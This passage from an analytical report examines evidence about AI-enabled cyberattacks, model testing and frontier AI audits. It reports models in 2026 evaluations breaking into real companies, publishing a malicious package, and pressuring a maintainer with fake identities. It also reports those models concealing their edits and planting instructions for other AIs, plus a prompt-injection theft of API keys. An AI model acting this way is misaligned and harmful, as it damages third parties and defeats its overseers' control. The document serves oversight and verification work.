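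The total is also wrong. Siegel and colleagues presented 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by ten groups in another of their tables. It could cover all ransomware only if no other group attacked anyone that year. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the share of the ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. The other two, Play and Medusa, made 539 attacks between them. The paper also describes all ten groups as "AI-associated", and by that label the share would have been 100%.

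Even if the label and the total were correct, the figure would not show that AI drove the attacks. BlackBasta did use AI, since leaked chats show its members discussing ChatGPT as a way to draft phishing messages, according to CSIS. But the chats don't show how many of the group's attacks began with an AI-written message, or whether one written by a person would have worked as well. To show that AI drove an attack, an investigator needs evidence that the group used AI in that attack, and that the attack would otherwise have failed, taken longer or done less damage. Without that requirement, the share of attacks counted as "AI-driven" will approach 100% as criminals adopt chatbots for routine office work.

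Siegel and colleagues similarly wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000% since 2022, but the press release they cited reported a 1,265% rise in all phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, whether or not AI wrote them. They also listed WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

Trade publications repeated the headline figure. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". The original paper had been out for more than six months when Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said that he monitored many of the groups and that they did not use AI.

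Beaumont and other critics also alleged undisclosed ties between MIT and Safe Security. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of the company, which was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page lists two of the authors as Safe Security staff but lists no board seats.

By October 31, MIT had taken the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated after "some recent reviews". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Siegel said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. That aim is sensible, but the paper had presented its figure as a measurement. The claim also remained in circulation after the paper was taken down. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reported that TechRadar had published both the original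 claim and the debunking, by the same reporter, without linking one to the other.

The critics' evidence has limits too. Beaumont said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and others who investigate break-ins agreed. Investigators can see how attackers got in, usually with stolen passwords or through unpatched software, but they often can't see whether a criminal asked a chatbot to write a script. Their experience is good evidence that AI was not running most ransomware attacks in 2025, but much weaker evidence that criminals were not using AI at all.

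### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Two weeks after MIT withdrew the paper, Anthropic made a claim with much better evidence. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them.

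The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude Code then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a live attack. They had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords.

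Anthropic had the logs, so there is little reason to doubt that the attackers used Claude. It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator accounted for at most about 14% of the total time. That figure excludes the time spent building the software that ran the campaign. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had built this software and that it was the hardest part.

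Anthropic also used the same percentage for different things. In a shorter post about the case, it wrote that AI had performed 80–90% of "the campaign". In December, Anthropic's Logan Graham testified under oath that the group had automated 80–90% of the work that previously required humans, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). AI could have done 85% of the tactical work but a much smaller share of the whole campaign.

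The shorter post originally stated that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The correction matters because the pace was part of the evidence for autonomy. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person to type, which shows that a program was operating Claude but not how many of the decisions Claude made by itself.

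Critics mainly objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files, that other organizations can look for in their own records. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without them, other organizations couldn't tell whether they had also been victims. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, or how often people had to step in.

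Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly. That would have helped some defenders, but it left everyone else unable to check the account. Klein also told CyberScoop that Anthropic blamed China because the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the group also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work on a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and attackers can fake a schedule. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence, which it could not disclose.

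Later evidence has made the account more detailed and more plausible. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that GTG-1002 had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and had used 30 known techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers in their data each used about as many. They argued that the group stood out because it had an AI agent link the techniques into a complete operation. In September, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. But all these details come from Anthropic, and Klein co-wrote the June analysis, so they are no more independent than the original report.

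A Russian case in Anthropic's September report has better outside support. A group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests, a method Microsoft had described in its own report in July. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack but doesn't establish how much AI contributed. The September report also has sections for indicators of compromise, which the November report lacked.

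### Three cases from the September report

Three of the cases that Anthropic described in September show how differently AI can figure in an incident.

The Russian group behind the hotel attacks used AI agents to maintain its malware. The agents monitored whether security products detected the group's tools and repeatedly rewrote any flagged ones until they went undetected. Anthropic concluded that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders can develop them.

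Security firms could help check Anthropic's account because they collect dated malware samples. If new versions of the group's tools used to appear weeks after each detection and now appear within hours, that would support the account. The samples wouldn't prove that AI rewrote the tools, since an ordinary program can also alter malware automatically.

Another group, probably based in Changsha, China, used Claude to look for new flaws. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group's automated system took apart the software of network devices, suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tried them on copies of the products. One part of the operation produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

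The word "possible" matters because Claude had exaggerated its findings when it worked for GTG-1002. Anthropic reported that the Changsha group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. To check that, outsiders would need to know the product and which of the maker's later fixes matched the group's findings.

In the third case, AI systems were also the target. A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection against an AI vendor's automated test environment and stole the vendor's API keys for several providers. The attacker used the stolen keys to run further attacks and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The goal was access to a Claude model Anthropic had not yet released, and Anthropic says every attempt failed.

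The theft of the keys is evidence that a company's own AI tools can give attackers a way in, not that AI has made attackers more skilled. The vendor's records should show which keys the attacker took, and the other providers could confirm whether anyone misused theirs. Anthropic can vouch only for its own systems, and it has an interest in reassuring people that its unreleased model stayed safe.

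### Why incident counts give no rates

Several organizations collect reports of incidents like these. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone. It relies largely on news reports and groups those about the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically scanning the news. These collections help readers find cases and learn what can go wrong, but their totals don't show how common AI attacks are or how fast they are increasing.

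One problem is the lack of a denominator. To calculate the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI, we would need a representative set of attacks that someone had examined for signs of AI, and news archives don't provide one. Developers could at least calculate how many accounts they ban for hacking per million active accounts, but Guru and colleagues give neither the total number of bans nor the number of users. They also treat each of the 832 accounts as one actor, although one attacker may have several accounts.

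Reporting is also selective. Many victims keep quiet, and journalists prefer unusual cases. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail about each one, so the sample may overrepresent attackers who used Claude heavily.

A change in how accounts are selected for a study can create a trend even when attackers' behavior stays the same. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. It could explain all of it if riskier accounts became about two and a half times as likely as before to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. Attackers also asked for more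 help with work inside networks they had already entered, which supports a real change, but those requests come from the same selected accounts.

A report of zero attacks is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. That could mean that the safeguards work, that attackers prefer models with fewer restrictions, or that Anthropic missed hacking that did occur.

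Incident counts also depend on definitions. One database might count the Russian malware, the Changsha research and the stolen API keys as three AI incidents. Another might exclude the malware because people could have rewritten it by hand, the research because finding a flaw is not an attack, and the stolen keys because the AI belonged to the victim. Compilers would also have to decide whether to include incidents that began during a developer's own tests. Changing any of these rules can make the total jump. Guru and colleagues want MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, to add categories for AI agents that run attacks by themselves. That would make future records more useful, but at first a rise in the new categories would partly reflect investigators learning to use them.

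### What an incident report should contain

Outsiders can't check every detail of an attack, but they could check far more if each report contained at least the following:

- when the attack happened, how many targets the attackers tried, how many they broke into, and whether any victim has confirmed it
- which AI models the attackers used, and whether the evidence comes from account logs, recovered files or inference
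- what the AI did and what people did at each stage, with the calculation behind any percentage
- where the AI failed, including refusals and invented results
- what the attackers could have done with ordinary tools
- indicators of compromise that other organizations can search for
- the reasons for blaming a particular group, and how confident the investigators are
- how the investigators found the case, and how they chose it over others
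- who paid for the investigation, and what the authors stand to gain

The withdrawn ransomware paper would fail on almost every point. Anthropic's November report gives the number of targets, the division of work and some of Claude's failures, but it omits indicators of compromise and the calculation behind its 80–90% figure.

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, such as when the attackers are still active or a victim has asked for privacy. Reporting an incident to a regulator by a legal deadline doesn't help the public unless the regulator publishes something. Investigators could still publish a hash commitment to the full report, name the organizations that have seen it, and set a date for releasing whatever is no longer sensitive. Anthropic already does much of this for software flaws.

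## Secrecy, access and the hazards of testing

An investigator who withholds details of an attack can at least name who has seen them. Claims about an unreleased model are harder to check, because the developer decides who may test it, how closely they may examine it and often what they may publish. Developers have some good reasons to be careful. In July 2026, several tests led to attacks on real organizations.

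### What testers learn from deeper access

| Access | What testers can learn | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product behaves for an ordinary user | What the model could do before release, or without its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a model failed, refused or suspected a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
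| Model internals | Hidden behaviors and the exact probability of an answer | How the company uses the model |
| Training records | Whether test answers or dangerous material were in the data | How much the model learned from them |
| Staff and documents | Whether the company follows its own rules | Whatever the company doesn't hand over |

Testers who can only send a model questions and read its output have black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. Casper co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is six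 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities, too many to search by guessing. Testers with white-box access can see and change the model's internal state. They can calculate which small changes to an input push the model toward a forbidden answer, and use that to guide a search that may still fail but depends much less on luck.

Partial access to the internals also helps testers. They may have to question a model thousands of times to see a rare dangerous answer, but if they can read the probability of each token, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly. If they can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, they may bring out abilities that its refusals hide.

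Even full technical access to a model cannot settle a claim about the company. Someone testing the public version of Claude could not have discovered that Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors also interview a company's staff and see its governance records and records of how it uses its computing power.

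According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators in January 2026 often still had only black-box access, sometimes with reasoning traces. Some testers have since had good black-box access. Apollo Research read GPT-5.5's reasoning, and AISI tested OpenAI's Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues count both kinds of access as black-box because the testers still can't look inside the model. They would reserve white-box access mainly for models far more capable than their predecessors, or models whose release depends on the test results.

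### The terms of a test

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The security firm Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Testers with three weeks or less can find obvious dangers using existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or rerun tests that failed. But longer tests may delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

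Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. When a developer has the right to approve a report, as OpenAI does with its outside assessors, readers can't tell whether the testers found nothing alarming or left out alarming findings at the developer's request.

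The developer also chooses the testers. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its member companies' practices, says that developers engage assessors at the times and to the depth most likely to produce useful results, which leaves that judgment to the developer. Suppose a careful team would find a certain flaw 80% of the time and a hurried team 20%. A developer that chooses the hurried team for its speed is four times as likely to miss the flaw, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. The Forum also acknowledges that repeating a developer's own test may require a nearly identical model and complete records of the prompts and scoring, which testers often can't get.

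Governments can also interfere with access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release, but had now dropped the request. AISI published its results on the Astra models in December, but the episode shows that a voluntary arrangement can easily break down.

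Developers have good reason to keep some things secret, including methods for getting past filters and a model's token probabilities, which a tester can use to work out details of the model's size and design that competitors would like to know. This justifies choosing testers carefully and limiting what they publish, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from everyone.

Security concerns don't justify hiding the terms of a test. A developer could publish how many days the testers had, what access they asked for and didn't get, whether the developer could change the report, and how many assessments remain unpublished. Attackers would learn almost nothing from this, and readers could judge much better how far to trust the results.

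### Irregular's misconfigured environment

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its findings from six of 141,006 runs, all involving an environment operated by Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

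In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company, found a real one with the same name online, and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In every run, its written reasoning showed that it eventually recognized the system as real, but that never led it to stop.

In another run, Mythos 5 noticed that the fictional company's instructions for employees included installing a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials it got from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT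 okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks were set to 2026.

In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best, and rightly warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

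OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the site had the same name as the test's fictional target, and a model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers usually check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company, but missed this little-known domain. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three. The companies may be counting differently, but outsiders would need the transcripts to find out.

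Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, which its staff found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the incident happened in January, during a set of tests that staff hadn't known had internet access, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is more reassuring, but it still depends on a Claude model's judgment of other Claude models.

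### The UK institute's cyber range

On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI began a test in which it gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two ranges. In ten of those runs, the models took 19 actions against real people or services outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

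In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people malicious files and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

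GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's model had left in public. It tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and it registered accounts with outside services. According to OpenAI, it also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI openly described the causes in its report. Some prompts had an error that made the task look impossible by the intended route, but the models also misbehaved in some of the runs without the error. The prompts listed which networks were in scope but didn't say how the models could use the internet. AISI also had no system for watching the runs as they happened.

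The figures don't give a reliable rate of misbehavior for either model. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one agent.

*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two criticisms of the evaluation. Some observers thought it obvious, after the Hugging Face case, that AISI should not have given the models open internet access. Others objected to calling the models "rogue" when their task was to hack into systems. But AISI released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their incidents, so outsiders could judge the second criticism.

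AISI later repeated the test in simulation to find out what the models had understood. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models did similar things. A reasoning trace in which a model says it is in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake. In July, Anthropic had described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. The new findings seem to weaken that argument, at least for Mythos 5.

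### Forms, fees and a false police tip

Models can also do harm in tests that have nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting at data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

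A model can waste an investigator's time without advanced hacking skills. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

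Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, few outsiders can check the company's judgment. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

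### Safer tests and less realistic ones

After these incidents, each organization changed its testing or said it would review it. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its review, and promised to monitor transcripts more closely and check its vendors more rigorously. Irregular disabled the faulty test and expanded its manual review. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain at any time. OpenAI said it would review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, credential handling, and when to stop a test.

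AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around October 1, with help from the NCSC. By then it had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which was previously standard in cyber tests. AISI also adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves (AISI, 2026).

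All this makes the tests less realistic. In a hacking test, a model that fails offline might succeed with a connection, but that is tolerable if testers treat the score as a lower bound. The lack of realism is a more serious problem for tests of how a model behaves on the web, because testers can build imitation websites but the model may treat them as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even then, since models also use that excuse when it isn't justified.

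Testers could recover some realism by giving models offline copies of common tools and documentation, or access to a short list of permitted sites. Running the same range with and without these would show how much difference they make.

Monitoring is hard, partly because incidents are rare. According to Irregular, its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real incident. Normal behavior in a hacking test also looks like an attack, so the monitor has to check whether the target is in scope as well as detect attacks.

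### Checking without revealing secrets

Some methods let outsiders check a claim while the developer keeps most of the underlying information private. The simplest is a secure room. The developer brings documents or a computer running the model, the testers bring their questions, and only agreed notes and conclusions leave the room. The testers still have to trust that the developer has shown them the right material, and the public has to trust the testers. The arrangement mainly requires staff time, background checks and escorts. Other industries use such rooms routinely, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR followed the same principle when it reviewed the fuller version of Anthropic's February risk report.

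Trusted hardware can replace some of that trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer supplies the encrypted model, the testers supply their encrypted questions, and both agree on the program that will run the test. The chip produces an attestation, which is a hash of the program and the model signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. The testers receive the score and the attestation, which shows which program ran on which model. They never see the model, and the developer never sees the questions.

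Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed program. They also have to trust that nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine, which is harder when the developer owns it. The attestation doesn't show that the public is getting the same model unless the developer also runs its public service on attested hardware.

Running a model inside a secure enclave need not slow it much. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. They tested speed, but Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) came closer to an audit in *Attestable Audits* by running standard benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Organizing an audit this way is harder than the computing, since enclaves still require all the parties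 to be online at once.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a hash commitment to the model, runs the model on the testers' questions, and returns the answers with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced them. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters. They still have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it. As with an enclave, they also need a way to know that the committed model is the one in public use.

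These proofs take far more computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generated a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 such proofs would take 250 hours on the same equipment. The leading models are probably many times larger, and a single hacking run can use 100 million tokens. Proofs may become practical sooner for small safety classifiers, and a developer could use them to show that the classifier its testers examined is the one that screened a particular request.

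## Audits of AI companies

In an audit, a third party uses non-public information to examine a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. This examination is needed because an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can show which model answered a tester's questions, but not whether the company guards that model properly or follows its own safety rules.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe how such audits could work for AI developers. They have a stake in the idea. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote these audits, and some of his coauthors work for organizations that could carry them out. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the nonprofit plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to be the auditor itself.

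### What a model test can miss

An accurate test of a model can still mislead people about the company. For example, a test of the public version of Claude would have missed a gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors had unfiltered access, and that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. To find the gap, an auditor would have had to list every place where the models ran and check the filters in each one.

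Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can miss risks. Auditors may examine a company's best-known product and never learn about a riskier model that only employees use. The company may add a tool or relax a filter after the auditors have tested a product. Auditors may find each component safe alone, although the components are dangerous together. Or they may find the public service secure while the model's weights (its parameters) are stored on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

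Auditors would look at a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of how the company uses its chips can reveal a large unannounced training run. Governance covers who makes safety decisions, how, and under what pressure. An auditor might compare a release checklist with the record of the decision to release, then ask the people involved whether anyone objected.

The proposal covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The first three correspond roughly to AI security risk. Brundage and colleagues checked the list against 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered all except those that involved other kinds of AI or did little harm. This is a modest test because a company whose model is stolen may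 never disclose the theft.

### From scope to expiry

An audit starts with a contract that states which risks, systems and period the auditors will examine, and what they will leave out. The auditors need the freedom to widen this scope if they find something unexpected, since a company can meet a narrowly worded commitment without addressing the main risk.

The auditors then need criteria, set in advance, for what counts as good enough. For weight security, one criterion might be that only people with a current need can copy the weights, and that a manager reviews the list of those people every month. Without criteria, two auditors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the company had passed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet.

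Auditors gather evidence from documents, logs, tests and interviews, and learn most by comparing these sources. For example, a policy may require monthly reviews, but the log may show that the last one was in March, and an engineer may explain that nobody has time to do them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

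The company sees the draft findings before publication so that it can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditors missed. Its objections should go on the record, along with the auditors' answers. The company may also fix problems at this stage, which is one of the main benefits of an audit. But the final report should describe what the auditors originally found, or readers will think the problems never existed.

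The audit report gives the audit's scope and level of assurance, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, and any recommendations. The company's board receives the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public may get only a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Audit conclusions need an expiry date or a list of changes that would invalidate them. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or serious incident as it happens, and continuously monitoring filters and other fast-changing settings. A conclusion would lapse when something it depends on changes, but nobody has yet agreed on how large that change must be.

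### Four assurance levels

An audit's assurance level indicates how much confidence its conclusion deserves. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since auditors could be highly confident that its security is poor. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | What readers still have to trust | Ready when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says, and that its other systems are no worse | Already possible |
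| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, incidents and safety decisions; staff from many teams | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditors | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
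| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Fortune (2026) compared it to the outside testing that AI companies already use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and their dates for both assume large investments soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

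A level 1 audit of the public product would have missed the gap in Anthropic's filters. A level 2 audit would have found it only if the auditors had happened to sample the contractors' platform. If a company runs its models in 40 settings and auditors choose eight at random, they have a one in five chance of picking any given one. They could improve those odds by choosing the riskiest settings, but only if they knew about them. A level 3 audit would have every setting in scope.

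### One security claim at each level

Suppose a company says, "Our model weights are protected against criminal hackers." Before auditors can check this claim, they have to establish which models it covers, whether it includes copies held by cloud providers, how much skill and money the hackers are assumed to have, and whether it covers attacks that use a bribed employee.

At level 1, the auditors read the security policy, interview the head of security and obtain a signed statement. They can also question the model, but they learn almost nothing from its answers about where the company stores the weights. They can conclude that the controls look adequate as described, but they rely on the company's word that the controls exist and work.

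At level 2, auditors compare the list of accounts that can read the model weights with the list of current staff. They also sample the access logs, read reports on past incidents and ask engineers how people get access in practice. They might find that 200 accounts can copy the weights when the policy allows 50, or that a former employee's account still works. If they find no problems, they can conclude that the controls worked in the systems they sampled, but a forgotten copy on an old research server could still be unprotected.

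At level 3, the auditors trace every known copy of the weights from training to deletion and can order an attack on any system that holds one. They also get alerts as changes happen, such as when an engineer opens a new route to the weights, and can then suspend their conclusion. They would probably catch the forgotten server, but someone who had tampered with the monitoring could still deceive them.

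At level 4, the auditors assume the company might be hiding a theft. They use logs that the company can't secretly alter, arrive at short notice, and offer staff a reward for reporting a theft that managers have concealed.

Even a level 4 audit conclusion would cover only attacks by criminals, and a state intelligence service might still succeed. The conclusion could also become outdated without any change at the company, because attackers can gain better tools. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a fairly well-secured simulated network from inside for about $168, so a criminal group with such a model could attempt attacks that once required experts.

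Auditors verifying a claim that user data is safe need to run similar checks on storage and access. They also need to test the model, which may reveal private data in its answers.

### Certificates, penetration tests and audits

An AI company might offer a security certificate as evidence for a claim about the security of its model weights. A management-system certificate shows that an outside certifier found an organized process for identifying security risks, choosing controls and correcting weaknesses. The company has to maintain that process to remain certified. The certificate covers only the parts of the company that it names, and a sound process can still leave vulnerabilities that an attacker would find.

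In a penetration test, testers try to reach a model's weights, often by combining several small weaknesses that would each seem harmless on a checklist. If they succeed, they have disproved the claim that the weights are secure. A failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't get in within the time and by the routes the company allowed. Failed searches for jailbreaks have the same limit.

A full audit can use both certificates and penetration tests, and check how well they support the company's claim. For example, the certificate might cover the office network and the penetration test might cover the public service, while the weights sit on a research cluster that was outside the scope of both. Both documents would then be accurate but would not support the claim. An auditor would also ask what earlier penetration testers had found and whether the company had fixed the problems.

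### Ruling out deception by the company

To rule out deception, auditors need to know they have seen everything important, which is much harder than checking what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data center on a USB stick, which takes minutes and may leave little trace, yet could make every other safeguard irrelevant.

Hidden training runs are easier to detect because they need so many chips. Auditors could compare the computing power a company owns with the work it says it did, a method called compute accounting. The records would have to be nearly complete. If a company had 100,000 chips and could account for 97% of their time over a year, the missing 3% would equal 12,000 chips running for three months. Compute accounting would not detect a stolen file or a disabled filter, since neither uses much computing power.

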